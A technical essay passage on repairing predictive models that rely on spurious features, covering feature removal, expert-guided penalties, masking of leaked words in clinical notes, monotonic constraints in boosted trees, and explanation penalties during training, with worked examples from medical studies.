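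Suppose there are three core features, with θ = (2, 2, 2) and β = (1, 2, −2), and a single training example, z = (1, 0, 0). For this example, y = 2 and s = 1. A model without s fits it by giving z1 a weight of 2, for a sum of squares of 4. A model with s can fit it by giving z1 and s a weight of 1 each, for a sum of only 2, so training prefers to use s. Because s = z1 + 2z2 − 2z3, the two models make these predictions:

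True value: 2z1 + 2z2 + 2z3

Without s: 2z1

With s: z1 + s = 2z1 + 2z2 − 2z3

The training example contains no information about z2 or z3. The model without s gives both zero weight, while the model with s in effect gives each a weight that happens to be right for z2 and wrong for z3. Removing s therefore makes predictions worse for a group of people who differ mainly in z2, but reduces the error from 4z3 to 2z3 for a group who differ mainly in z3. (One sentence in the paper reverses these two effects, but the paper's weights imply the version given here.) If z2 and z3 vary independently, removing s raises the average squared error whenever the variance of z2 is more than three times that of z3.

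In general, the weight on the spurious feature is

w = θᵀΠβ / (1 + βᵀΠβ)

where Π keeps only the directions in which the training examples vary. In the example this is 2/(1 + 1) = 1. Removal hurts when the target and the spurious feature are related in similar ways in the directions that training covered and in those it did not. Developers can't observe the second relationship in their training data. Khani and Liang also prove that making the spurious feature independent of the target, by balancing the dataset, does not settle whether removal will help.

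They also show that removing one of two spurious features can increase reliance on the other. In one example, each feature has a weight of 2/3, and deleting one raises the other's weight to 1.

Their experiments used more realistic data. One network predicted whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was a separate yes-or-no input for whether the celebrity was wearing earrings. They trained the network on 1,000 labelled photographs and averaged the results over 50 runs.

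| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earrings input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy fell by one percentage point, and accuracy for people wearing both fell by almost 11 points. But worst-group accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1%, and average-group accuracy rose from 73.3% to 77.6%. These two measures are better suited to testing a repair, and by them removal was an improvement, although it made the network noticeably less accurate for the two largest groups that fitted the stereotype. The photographs presumably still showed many of the earrings, so the network may have kept some of its reliance on them.

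In a second experiment, Khani and Liang removed 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black", from a model that detects toxic comments. Accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. The largest gap between identity terms in the detection of toxic comments shrank from 70 percentage points to 28. Among comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless ones but fell by 40 on toxic ones. Some of this loss is hard to avoid, because certain comments are toxic only when they refer to a particular group.

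More training data reduces the problem, since fewer directions remain unseen. Khani and Liang also propose using unlabelled data. The original model, which uses the spurious feature, predicts labels for 50,000 more photographs, and a new model without the feature is trained on both those predictions and the real labels. This brought overall accuracy in the lipstick task back to 83.2%, but accuracy for people wearing only earrings stayed at 58.7%. The method could backfire in a hospital. If the original model gave transferred patients a high risk, the new model would learn from its predictions to identify those patients by their missing laboratory results.

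### Discounting features that experts do not recognise

Developers may not know which features are spurious but may have a list of accepted risk factors. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Credible Models*, introduced an early method of using such a list in linear models. It adds a penalty to the training loss, called expert yielded estimates (EYE):

J = ‖θU‖₁ + √(‖θU‖₁² + ‖θK‖₂²)

Here θK contains the weights on the known risk factors and θU the weights on all other features. ‖θU‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and ‖θK‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose that a known risk factor and an unlisted feature are identical in the training data and need a total weight of 1 between them. The penalty is √1 = 1 if all the weight is on the known factor, 1 + √1 = 2 if it is all on the unlisted feature, and about 1.21 if it is split equally. Training therefore puts the weight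 on the known factor. The lasso, a common penalty on the sum of all absolute weights, would be 1 in every case, so the choice between the features would be arbitrary.

Wang, Oh and colleagues used the penalty to predict which hospital patients would catch *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection. They had data on 143,602 hospital stays and 4,739 features, of which 264 represented known risk factors. Their model's AUC was 0.753, compared with 0.760 for the lasso and 0.768 for the best alternative. A model restricted to the 264 features reached only 0.598, so removing every feature that experts had not listed would have made the predictions much worse.

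To see whether the model favoured known risk factors, they ranked its features by weight and measured how well the top of the ranking matched the experts' list. The score, average precision, was 0.204 with the new penalty and at most 0.033 with the others. Shuffling the list so that it named features at random hardly changed the AUC, which was 0.748.

The result is mainly evidence of plausibility, or how closely an explanation matches what people expect. The researchers designed the penalty to favour listed features and then measured how many of them it favoured. They did not test whether the penalty helped the model perform better at a hospital with different routines.

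In 2022, Wang, Jabbour and colleagues extended the penalty to neural networks, explicitly to reduce reliance on shortcuts. They use the strongest penalty that doesn't significantly reduce validation accuracy. If no known factor can replace the shortcut, this criterion will rule out any penalty strong enough to remove it, just as ordinary validation can rule out other repairs.

*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) examines what happens when the experts' list is incomplete. In simulated data and a linear model, penalties worked well if the shortcut correlated only with listed causes. If it also correlated with real causes missing from the list, the lasso and the EYE penalty could increase the model's reliance on it. Suppose that two unlisted causes should each have a weight of 1 and that the shortcut equals their sum in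 the training data. The lasso penalty is then 2 if the model uses the causes, but only 1 if it uses the shortcut.

Only one method worked in this situation. It penalises each feature according to an estimate of how much that feature really affects the outcome, and Hong and colleagues supplied an estimate close to zero for the shortcut. In practice, someone who could supply that estimate would already know which feature was the shortcut. In simulated data, the penalties were also less effective in a neural network than in a linear model, even when the shortcut correlated only with listed causes. On one real text dataset, penalties strong enough to suppress the shortcut also made predictions worse.

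### Masking words that leak a decision

In clinical notes, the features are words, and a word such as "dispo" (short for disposition, or where a patient goes next) can reveal a decision before the hospital formally records it. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (Cho, Bow and colleagues, 2026) uses explanations to find such words and removes them before training the final model. Its models predicted whether a patient would go home the day after planned spine surgery, and were trained on 1,251 patients and 10,627 features, most of them words and phrases. As in Khani and Liang's argument, there were far more features than patients.

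The pipeline masks obvious phrases, such as "discharge" and "by morning", by a fixed rule. To find out what else a model might exploit, Cho and colleagues train a language model on unmasked notes and compute a SHAP value for each word. The software then masks a word if its SHAP value is in the top 1% and it matches a list of discharge-related terms. They choose the words using only the training patients, then train new models on the masked notes.

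| Model | AUC before and after | Brier score before and after | Next-day discharges found, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes only | 0.88, 0.85 | 0.09, 0.07 | 68%, 57% |
| Notes and structured data, boosted trees | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.09, 0.02 | 82%, 0% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Masking made the model that used only notes slightly worse at ranking patients but slightly improved its probabilities. Its precision, the share of predicted discharges that were correct, also rose from 61% to 66%.

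The combined model stopped predicting next-day discharge for anyone at the usual threshold of 50%. It still ranked patients well, so a lower threshold might make it useful again. Its Brier score improved greatly, but probably because next-day discharge was rarer in the second evaluation. About 22% of patients went home the next day in the first evaluation, whereas the figures for the second imply only about 4%. Giving every patient the average probability would score about 0.17 in the first evaluation and 0.04 in the second. Both models roughly halve that score, so there is little sign that masking improved the combined model's probabilities.

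The method can mask only words that match a list written in advance, so it can confirm a suspected leak but can't remove an unexpected one. The choice of notes may have caused another leak. For patients who went home the day after surgery, Cho and colleagues used only notes from the day of surgery. For longer stays, they used notes up to two days before discharge. A note from the third day after surgery therefore shows that the patient didn't go home on the first day after surgery, even if it doesn't mention discharge.

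Leaving out the notes altogether may have been the better fix. A model that used only structured data, such as details recorded around the time of surgery, had an AUC of 0.95 and a Brier score of 0.04. If those figures come from a comparable group of patients, the notes added a risk of leakage without making the predictions more accurate.

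## Forcing a feature's effect to run in one direction

Deleting the asthma term from a pneumonia model discards everything the model learned about asthma, and redrawing the term by hand means that someone has to choose the size of the effect. A monotonic constraint is a rule in training that predicted risk may never fall (or never rise) as a given feature increases. The developer chooses only the direction, and training determines the size of the effect. XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, part of the documentation for a widely used program that trains boosted trees, defines an increasing constraint as

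f(x1, …, x, …, xn) ≤ f(x1, …, x′, …, xn) whenever x ≤ x′

where f is the model's prediction and all the other features keep their values. For a decreasing constraint, the prediction may only fall or stay level as x increases. Both rules allow equality, so a model that doesn't use the feature at all also satisfies them.

### Sign limits in risk scores

In a linear model, a monotonic constraint limits the sign of a coefficient. Hospitals use many simple models of this kind, in which staff add up points for each risk factor. *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment* (Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues, 2025) recalculates the points in a score for patients' risk of falling. Its method can require βj ≥ 0 for every known risk factor and βj ≤ 0 for every protective one. It can also order related items, so that taking two drugs that raise the risk of falls never earns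 fewer points than taking one.

*Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) divides each measurement into ranges and constrains how the points change from one range to the next. The constraint is applied to four measurements, including BUN, a marker of kidney function. In one of the paper's scores, a BUN between 15 and 23 adds two points, a BUN between 23 and 64 adds five, and anything higher adds seven. Without the constraint, a drop in deaths among heavily treated patients could have given the highest range fewer points than the one below it.

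A sign limit often removes an effect instead of reversing it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma and that five of them die, compared with 95 of the other 900. A logistic model with asthma as its only feature gives asthma a coefficient of ln(5/95) − ln(95/805), or about −0.81. If the developer requires the coefficient to be zero or more, training will set it to zero, because the loss rises as the coefficient moves further above −0.81. The model then predicts a 10% risk for everyone, as it would if the developer had deleted the asthma field.

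### How boosted trees enforce the constraint

A boosted model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the earlier trees. If no tree's output falls as a feature increases, the sum can't fall either, so the software can enforce the constraint one tree at a time.

Each split in a tree divides the patients at some value of a feature and gives each side its own output. With an increasing constraint, the software rejects any split that would give the lower output to the side with higher values of the feature. If this rules out every candidate split, the software leaves that group of patients undivided.

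This check is not enough by itself, because later splits can undo the order that an earlier one established. The software therefore also passes limits down the tree. In scikit-learn, another popular library, *grower.py* computes the midpoint between the two outputs after each split on a constrained feature. With an increasing constraint, the midpoint becomes an upper limit for all later outputs on the low side and a lower limit for those on the high side. Splits on unconstrained features pass on the limits they inherited.

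Suppose a tree predicts whether bladder cancer will return, and its output is the average recurrence rate in each final group. Of 100 invented patients, 60 have early-stage (Ta) cancer, with a recurrence rate of 30%. The other 40 have a more advanced stage (T1), with a rate of 50%. If the output is constrained not to decrease as stage advances, the software accepts this split because 30% is less than 50%. It then uses the midpoint, 40%, as a limit, so no later output may exceed 40% for Ta or fall below 40% for T1. The tree next splits both groups by the number of tumours, which has no constraint.

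| Group | Patients | Observed recurrence | Output with the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ta, one tumour | 30 | 10% | 10% |
| Ta, several tumours | 30 | 50% | 40% |
| T1, one tumour | 20 | 60% | 60% |
| T1, several tumours | 20 | 40% | 40% |

Without the limits, changing a patient with several tumours from Ta to T1 would lower the predicted risk from 50% to 40%. With them, the prediction stays at 40%.

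The midpoint rule can be stricter than necessary. If the two T1 groups had recurrence rates of 45% and 55%, the software would lower the second group's output from 50% to 40%, although 50% would not have broken the constraint. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) gives a similar example, in which the first two outputs are 0.3 and 0.6 and the midpoint of 0.45 caps a group whose true value is 0.7. The paper proposes setting limits from the outputs of the groups that could conflict. On census data, its best method reduced the loss by up to 1% early in training, but by only about 0.1% when the model performed best, presumably because later trees correct much of the midpoint rule's error.

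### A bladder cancer model with reversed risk factors

In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) applied monotonic constraints to a model with several reversed effects. The model predicts whether bladder cancer that has not reached the muscle of the bladder wall will return after treatment. The data came from BOXIT, a British trial that enrolled 472 patients at 51 sites between 2007 and 2012. The researchers left out 37 patients who had no recurrence but were followed for less than two years. The cancer returned in 153 of the remaining 435 patients.

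In a bladder cancer study, researchers trained boosted trees on 18 predictors and constrained seven of them so that higher values could not lower the predicted risk. The seven were tumour stage, tumour grade, carcinoma in situ (a flat, aggressive cancer of the bladder lining), the number of tumours, tumour diameter, the rate of earlier recurrences and age. The researchers took the directions from European risk tables and guidelines. To compare this model with the same model without constraints, they divided the patients into five parts, trained both models on four and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this with different divisions until they had 50 pairs of models.

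Their counterfactual direction test checks each constrained feature separately. The software changes one patient's value to the next-worse value that occurs in the data, such as from stage Ta to T1, keeps everything else the same and records whether the predicted risk falls. The violation rate for feature j is

Vj = (1/Nj) Σ 1[ f(patient i with feature j one step worse) < f(patient i) ]

where Nj is the number of patients whose value could get worse, and 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The table gives the results for the unconstrained model, averaged over the 50 runs. The last two columns give the correlation between a feature's value and its SHAP value, which is negative if higher values tend to lower the prediction.

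| Feature made worse | Predicted risk fell | Largest fall, percentage points | SHAP correlation, unconstrained | SHAP correlation, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | 20.2 | −0.66 | +0.67 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 21.8 | −0.85 | +0.88 |
| Tumour grade | 74.3% | 17.5 | −0.78 | +0.91 |
| Age | 40.0% | 20.4 | +0.34 | +0.91 |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | 6.6 | +0.87 | +0.92 |
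| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 11.9 | +0.84 | +0.87 |
| Rate of earlier recurrences | 7.6% | 10.8 | +0.78 | +0.79 |

With the constraints, the violation rate was zero for all seven features. The average AUC was 0.723, compared with 0.718 without constraints and 0.628 for one of the risk tables that doctors use. The difference between the two boosted models was not statistically significant. Correcting the unconstrained model's calibration made its probabilities more accurate overall but did not remove the reversed effects.

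A simpler model would not have avoided the problem. In a logistic regression on the same predictors, the coefficient was negative for carcinoma in situ in all 50 runs, for grade in 47 and for stage in 41.

### Why the constraint silenced three risk factors

The reversal was already in the data. The cancer returned in 45.1% of patients with stage Ta, 28.4% of those with T1 and 18.8% of those with Tis, the study's name for the stage in which carcinoma in situ is the main finding. Because there are three ordered stages, a tree's first split on stage can go in only two places. It can separate Ta from the rest, with recurrence rates of 45.1% and 26.4%, or Tis from the rest, with rates of 18.8% and 37.2%. Both splits run opposite to the direction the constraint requires, so the constraint rejects them, and a tree can use stage only within smaller groups of patients where the expected pattern holds.

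The constraint lowered stage to a median rank of 17th out of 18 predictors by mean absolute SHAP value, grade to 15th and carcinoma in situ to 18th. The constrained model's SHAP correlations are strongly positive, but a correlation measures only how consistent an effect's direction is, not how large the effect is. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint "silences" these three features. They consider this safer than keeping an inverted effect, and they may well be right for a hospital with different treatment habits. But a doctor who expects the predicted risk to rise with stage will find that it hardly changes.

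Deleting stage, grade and carcinoma in situ might have worked about as well. When the researchers kept only the five predictors with the largest SHAP values, the AUC was 0.727. Those five probably didn't include the three features, which did not rank among the top ten in any run.

The training method guarantees a violation rate of zero, so that rate is not independent evidence that the repair worked. If the researchers had instead required risk to fall with stage, a test of that requirement would also have found no violations. The test is informative for the unconstrained model, because its training did not guarantee the result.

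Its rates for that model count a fall of a hundredth of a percentage point the same as a fall of 20 points, so they still need careful reading. Abbas and colleagues regard the number of tumours as the decisive case. In the raw data, recurrence rose with the number of tumours, as expected, but the unconstrained model reversed the effect in 19.7% of the tests, so some violations did not come from an overall reversal in the data. With only 435 patients, however, many of the violations could be small irregularities that the boosted trees fitted to noise. The test can also create impossible patients, for example by changing someone from T1 to Tis while leaving the separate field for carcinoma in situ as "no".

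### What the SHAP plots showed

Abbas and colleagues conclude that SHAP did not reveal the reversal. This is true of the usual plots. The bar chart of importance does not show the direction of an effect. The more detailed plot does, but it included only the top ten predictors, and stage and carcinoma in situ were not among them.

The signed SHAP values did reveal the reversed effects, so the failure was in choosing which SHAP results to look at. In the unconstrained model, 94.7% of the attributions for stage and 99.7% of those for carcinoma in situ ran against the expected direction. A developer who had listed the seven features in advance and checked the sign of each correlation would have found all three reversed effects without a new test.

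The direction test is more useful for partial reversals. For the number of tumours, the prediction moved the wrong way for about one patient in five, even though the feature's SHAP correlation is +0.84. The test also measures the model's output directly, so it doesn't require dividing credit among correlated features.

### Whether the expected direction was right

Abbas and colleagues suspect the treatment paradox, because patients with more advanced disease probably received more intensive treatment. They could not test this because the trial has no measure of treatment intensity that is sufficiently independent of disease severity. According to *Effects of Bladder Cancer on UK Healthcare Costs*, the trial randomised patients to receive the drug celecoxib or a placebo in addition to standard treatment. Randomisation therefore did not balance standard treatment across disease stages.

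The researchers did rule out the possibility that leaving out patients with short follow-up had distorted the relationship between stage and recurrence. Higher stage was also associated with a lower rate of recurrence among all 472 patients (hazard ratio 0.59, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.77).

Stage may also be a weak predictor of recurrence in patients who receive modern treatment. Abbas and colleagues cite earlier research on patients given long-term BCG, which stimulates the immune system in the bladder. In that research, the number of tumours and the rate of earlier recurrences predicted whether the cancer returned, while stage and grade predicted whether it progressed or killed the patient. Some of the study's constraint directions come from risk tables that predate this long-term treatment. A constraint that is right for predicting death could therefore be wrong, or at least unnecessary,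 for predicting recurrence.

Nobody has yet tested the constrained model on patients from outside the trial or in clinical use. When the researchers held out one group of sites at a time, the pooled AUC was 0.721 with and without constraints. But all the sites followed the same trial, so this does not show how the model performs where doctors treat advanced disease differently, which is where the constraint should help most. The dataset is also small. By a standard formula for sample size, a model with 18 predictors would need 1,454 patients.

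### Effects on accuracy in larger datasets

A much larger study of prostate cancer also found no loss of accuracy. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) predicted ten-year survival after treatment for 85,432 American patients. They asked five clinicians how each feature should affect survival, kept the features on which most agreed, and discussed these with a clinical colleague. This produced nine constraints, including ones for age, cancer stage and the level of prostate-specific antigen in the blood.

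Without constraints, the average predicted survival moved up and down as stage or antigen level increased, even in a model trained on 68,345 patients. The constraints removed these reversals, and the AUC was 0.77 with or without them. When Vallon and colleagues trained on smaller samples, the constrained model did better than the unconstrained one with 100 or 200 patients and about the same with more. Constraints can help in small samples because they stop the model from fitting some of the noise.

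Constraints sometimes make a model's predictions worse. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compared constrained and unconstrained boosted trees on five public datasets for predicting loan defaults or bankruptcy, using three software libraries. Constraints lowered the AUC by roughly zero to 2.9% of its original value, though in a few cases it rose slightly. The largest drops were in data on Polish companies, where Koklev constrained 41 of 64 features. The Brier score on that dataset also got about 13% worse.

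Koklev then reversed the constraints. With one of the libraries, the average loss in AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and on one dataset it rose from 0.2% to 21.2%. He suggests reconsidering a constraint if the loss is unusually large. This is sensible for loan data if the recorded defaults reflect the real risk. With a treatment paradox, however, the medically correct direction conflicts with the data, so a loss of accuracy cannot show whether the constraint or the data is misleading.

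### Features without a known direction or order

A developer has to know the right direction before training. Many clinical measurements, such as blood sodium, have no single right direction because both low and high values are dangerous. Requiring risk to rise with sodium could correct the false drop in risk above 150 mEq/L that Lengerich and colleagues found in intensive care records, but it would also prevent the model from predicting higher risk for patients whose sodium is too low. The developer could instead apply the constraint only above the healthy range, for example by editing that part of the curve in an additive model.

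The feature's values also need a meaningful order. Admission sources, such as an emergency room, a nursing home or another hospital, usually have none. If the data code these three as 0, 1 and 2, an increasing constraint would require patients from another hospital to have at least as high a predicted risk as similar patients from a nursing home, only because of the numbering. Koklev leaves such unordered categories unconstrained.

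Turning admission source into a yes-or-no field for transfer gives it an order, but the right direction for the constraint is still unclear. Transferred patients died more often than others across South Korea but less often at the trauma centre in Busan. At the first invented hospital, where transfer has a coefficient of +2.10, an increasing constraint would leave the coefficient unchanged, and a decreasing one would set it to zero, which amounts to deleting the field. The transfer model relies on a relationship that changes between hospitals, and a constraint on direction does not address that. Removing the feature, or using another method that reduces the model's reliance on it, is usually more suitable.

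### Proxies that carry the forbidden effect

A constraint applies only to the features that the developer lists. In the online discussion *Monotone models*, Garve asked for monotonic constraints in InterpretML, a software library for additive models, and Caruana replied with the example of a dataset with two copies of a feature, only one of them constrained. In the invented pneumonia data, training could give the constrained copy of the asthma field a coefficient of +1.00 and the other copy −1.81. The constrained term would look correct, but the net effect for patients with asthma would still be −0.81. The direction test would not detect this either if it changed only the constrained copy.

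Composite features, which combine several measurements, can have the same effect. A risk category that includes tumour stage would let a model reproduce the reversed effect of stage without breaking the constraint on stage. Abbas and colleagues therefore left out composites that contained stage or carcinoma in situ. They also excluded the number and duration of initial treatment doses, because an early recurrence cuts this treatment short, so these fields would leak the outcome. But they kept a field for whether the patient had received any initial treatment, which could act as a proxy for stage if doctors gave this treatment more often to patients with advanced disease.

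The AUC in their study may therefore have stayed the same because stage, grade and carcinoma in situ added little to the original model, or because the constrained model used other fields in their place. To find out which, the researchers could change stage together with the fields that depend on it, or try to predict stage from the 11 unconstrained predictors.

Because of this problem, the documentation for InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* model recommends applying constraints after training. The software trains an additive model without constraints, then adjusts one curve with isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never moves in the wrong direction. For example, if a curve has heights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 at three equally common feature values, forcing it never to decrease replaces the last two heights with their average, giving 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. The other curves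 stay the same, so they cannot compensate for the change. This has the same advantage as deleting a term after training, and it also depends on training having assigned the effect to the right term.

The adjustment does not affect terms for pairs of features, so InterpretML's developers advise leaving out any pair that includes the constrained feature. Garve objected that adjusting a finished model only changes its output and that constraints belong in training. The developers later added constraints during training, but they recommend them mainly when the true relationship is certain to run in one direction, as in some physical systems.

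### Why a constraint does not estimate the effect of treatment

In the invented pneumonia data, the constrained model predicts a 10% risk of death for patients with asthma. Under the hospital's current care, 5% of them die, so the prediction is too high for forecasting deaths there. A doctor deciding whether a patient with asthma can safely stay at home needs to know the risk without intensive care. Neither adding a constraint nor editing the term by hand can provide that. The constraint only stops the model from predicting a lower risk because of asthma. Abbas and colleagues say that their constraints make no causal claim and do not estimate the effect of any treatment.

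Ganjkhanloo and colleagues had the same difficulty with falls, because a patient who received precautions and did not fall may have been at low risk or may have been protected. They excluded these patients from training. As high-risk examples they used only patients who fell despite precautions, and as low-risk examples only patients who did not fall and had not received intensive precautions. This avoids training the model to treat successful prevention as low risk. However, the remaining patients are not representative, and their outcomes do not show how many of the excluded patients would have fallen without precautions.

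## Penalising a model's explanations during training

Developers can delete or constrain a feature when it has its own column in the data. A hospital tag on an X-ray has no column, because its position can vary from image to image. If someone can mark the tag in each training image, developers can leave the images as they are and add an explanation penalty, a term in the training loss that punishes attribution to features marked as irrelevant:

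total loss = prediction loss + λ × explanation loss

The prediction loss is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and the explanation loss grows with the attribution to the marked pixels. λ sets how much the explanation loss counts relative to the prediction loss. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training, but if λ is very large, the explanation loss dominates and training does little to fit the labels.

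### The Right for the Right Reasons loss

Most later methods build on a loss from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. It uses gradients as the explanation:

L = −Σn Σk ynk log ŷnk + λ1 Σn Σd ( And × ∂/∂xnd Σk log ŷnk )² + λ2 Σi θi²

Here n numbers the training examples, k the classes and d the input features, such as pixels. The first term is the ordinary log loss, where ynk is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷnk is the model's predicted probability for that class. In the second term, xnd is the value of feature d in example n, and the mask And is 1 if someone has marked that feature as irrelevant in that example and 0 otherwise. The gradient measures how fast the log probabilities change as the feature changes, so this term is large when the model is sensitive to features marked as irrelevant. The third term is a common penalty on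 the size of the model's parameters, θi, which keeps the model smooth.

The loss penalises large gradients on irrelevant features and does not penalise the others. Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients on relevant features, but a relevant feature can rightly have a small gradient when the model is sure of its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. They also preferred a penalty to removing the marked pixels, because people draw masks imprecisely. An example without a mask adds nothing to the second term, so developers don't have to mark all of the data.

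As with other repairs, choosing λ1 by ordinary validation would lead to values that leave the shortcut in place. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ1 until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size, and found that making it ten times larger or smaller than this made little difference. They used a λ1 of 1,000 in most of their experiments.

### Choosing between identical features

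Suppose that a model computes the score w1x1 + w2x2, where x1 is a real sign of disease and x2 is a hospital tag. In every training case the two are identical, so the score is (w1 + w2)x1 and the data determine only the sum of the weights. If the best sum is 2, all of these pairs fit equally well:

| w1 | w2 | Score with sign and tag | Score with sign, no tag | w2² | w1² + w2² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
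| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

The gradient of the score with respect to the tag is w2. If the mask marks the tag and the penalty applies to this gradient, the explanation loss is w2², which is zero only in the first row. Training therefore picks the model that ignores the tag, and this model gives the right score at a hospital that doesn't use tags.

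The ordinary penalty on parameter size pulls the other way, because the sum of squares is smallest when the two features share the weight. With both penalties, the weight on the tag is

w2 = 2λ2 / (λ1 + 2λ2)

If λ1 and λ2 are equal, this is 0.67. If λ1 is 100 times larger, it is 0.02.

In real data, the sign of disease is usually noisier than the tag, so switching from the tag to the sign also increases the prediction loss. An unmarked proxy for the tag causes more trouble, because the model can shift the tag's weight to it without penalty.

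### Early results

Ross and colleagues first tested the loss on small problems with known shortcuts. One used handwritten digits with a grey square in a random corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate in training but only 55% in testing, compared with 96% on digits without squares. When they penalised the network for relying on the squares, test accuracy returned to the level for digits without squares. In another test, they attached four measurements of flowers to records of breast tumours. Removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered accuracy from 92% to 81% for a network trained without the penalty, but made almost no difference for one trained with it.

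Another version of the method needs no masks. It trains a model, marks the features with the largest gradients, and trains another model that is penalised for relying on them. One round was enough to produce a model that no longer relied on the grey squares. Each round produces a model that relies on different features, and an expert then has to decide which model's features make the most sense for the task.

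Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, proposed a training loop in which the model presents a prediction with its explanation, an expert corrects either one, and training continues with the correction. Their main case was a network that detects a fungal disease in discs cut from sugar beet leaves. Heatmaps showed that the network was using the agar around the leaf to identify infected samples. A biologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, so the researchers masked it in every image. They penalised gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, which responds to visual patterns larger than single pixels.

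On the images that recorded many wavelengths, including some outside visible light, the correction lowered accuracy averaged over the two classes from 99% to 95%. The researchers had no test images without the shortcut, so they painted over the background. The correction raised accuracy from 81% to 87% when they used the background's average colour, and from 50%, which is chance, to 82% when they used the average colour of the whole image. The size of the benefit therefore depends heavily on the colour used.

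No tested setting made the network completely ignore the background in ordinary colour photographs. The corrected network for the other images relied mainly on wavelengths that colour photographs don't record, so the photographs probably contained too little legitimate evidence for the network to use instead of the agar.

Schramowski and colleagues also retrained a network on a set of photographs that included the horse images with source tags. Its heatmaps stopped highlighting the tag, and its test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The test horses came from the same tagged collection, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the network had stopped relying on the tag.

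### Shortcuts that a gradient misses

In the two-feature example, the model is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere. A neural network's gradient can change from point to point, and the penalty measures it only at the training examples. Suppose that t is 1 if an image has a tag and 0 if it doesn't, and that the tag contributes

3t² − 2t³

to a network's score. This is 0 without the tag and 1 with it. But its gradient is 6t(1 − t), which is zero at both values. Every training image has t equal to 0 or 1, so the explanation loss is exactly zero while the tag still adds a full point to the score.

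*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) shows the same problem in a small network with two features. A gradient penalty made the network ignore small changes in the spurious feature around each training point, but the decision boundary curved between those points, so a larger change could still alter the answer. A strong penalty on parameter size straightened the boundary, but it smooths the model in every direction, so it also restricts how the network can respond to legitimate features.

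Gradients also vanish where the output has levelled off, or saturated. In a logistic model, the gradient of the predicted probability p is p(1 − p) times the feature's weight. At p = 0.999, this is about a thousandth of the weight, so a penalty on that gradient would hardly penalise a shortcut that had made the model very confident. Ross and colleagues largely avoid this at the output by using log probabilities. For two classes, the gradient in their penalty is (1 − 2p) times the weight, which is nearly full size at p = 0.999 but zero at p = 0.5. However, units inside the network can level off too. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, point out that an important feature can then have a gradient of zero.

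They replace the gradient at one point with expected gradients, an average over paths between examples:

φi(x) = E[ (xi − x′i) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xi ]

The software draws another training example, x′, and a random number α between 0 and 1, then computes the gradient at the point a fraction α of the way from x′ to x. For the tag above, the gradient averages 1 along the path from t = 0 to t = 1, so the attribution for that path is 1, which matches the tag's real effect. In practice, one random draw per training example at each step is enough because the errors average out.

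Erion and colleagues also penalised explanations without marking any feature as irrelevant. Their attribution priors express general preferences, for example that neighbouring pixels should have similar attributions or that a model should rely on few features. To predict whether patients would survive ten years, they trained models on samples of only 100 patients from a dataset of 13,000. A penalty that concentrated attribution in a few features gave more accurate predictions than the other penalties they tried. On a set of small photographs, smoother attributions made a network much less sensitive to added noise but lowered its accuracy on images without added noise from 93% to 85%. These preferences can make a model simpler or less sensitive to noise, but they don't identify which features are spurious.

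### Penalising groups of pixels

A gradient for each pixel separately can't distinguish the colour of a digit from its shape. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, used contextual decomposition instead, which splits a network's class scores into two parts:

g(x) = β(x) + γ(x)

β(x) is the contribution of a chosen group of pixels and γ(x) is everything else. The software carries this split through the network layer by layer. The explanation loss is the absolute difference between the group's contribution, converted to a probability scale, and a target, which is usually zero for a spurious feature. Developers can also penalise single pixels while leaving combinations of pixels free.

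In one test, each digit had its own colour in training, and the colours were inverted in testing. An ordinary network and one trained with the gradient penalty were both right 0.2% of the time. The contextual decomposition penalty raised accuracy to 31.0%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. On an easier problem, with grey squares in the corners of the images, all the penalties worked about equally well.

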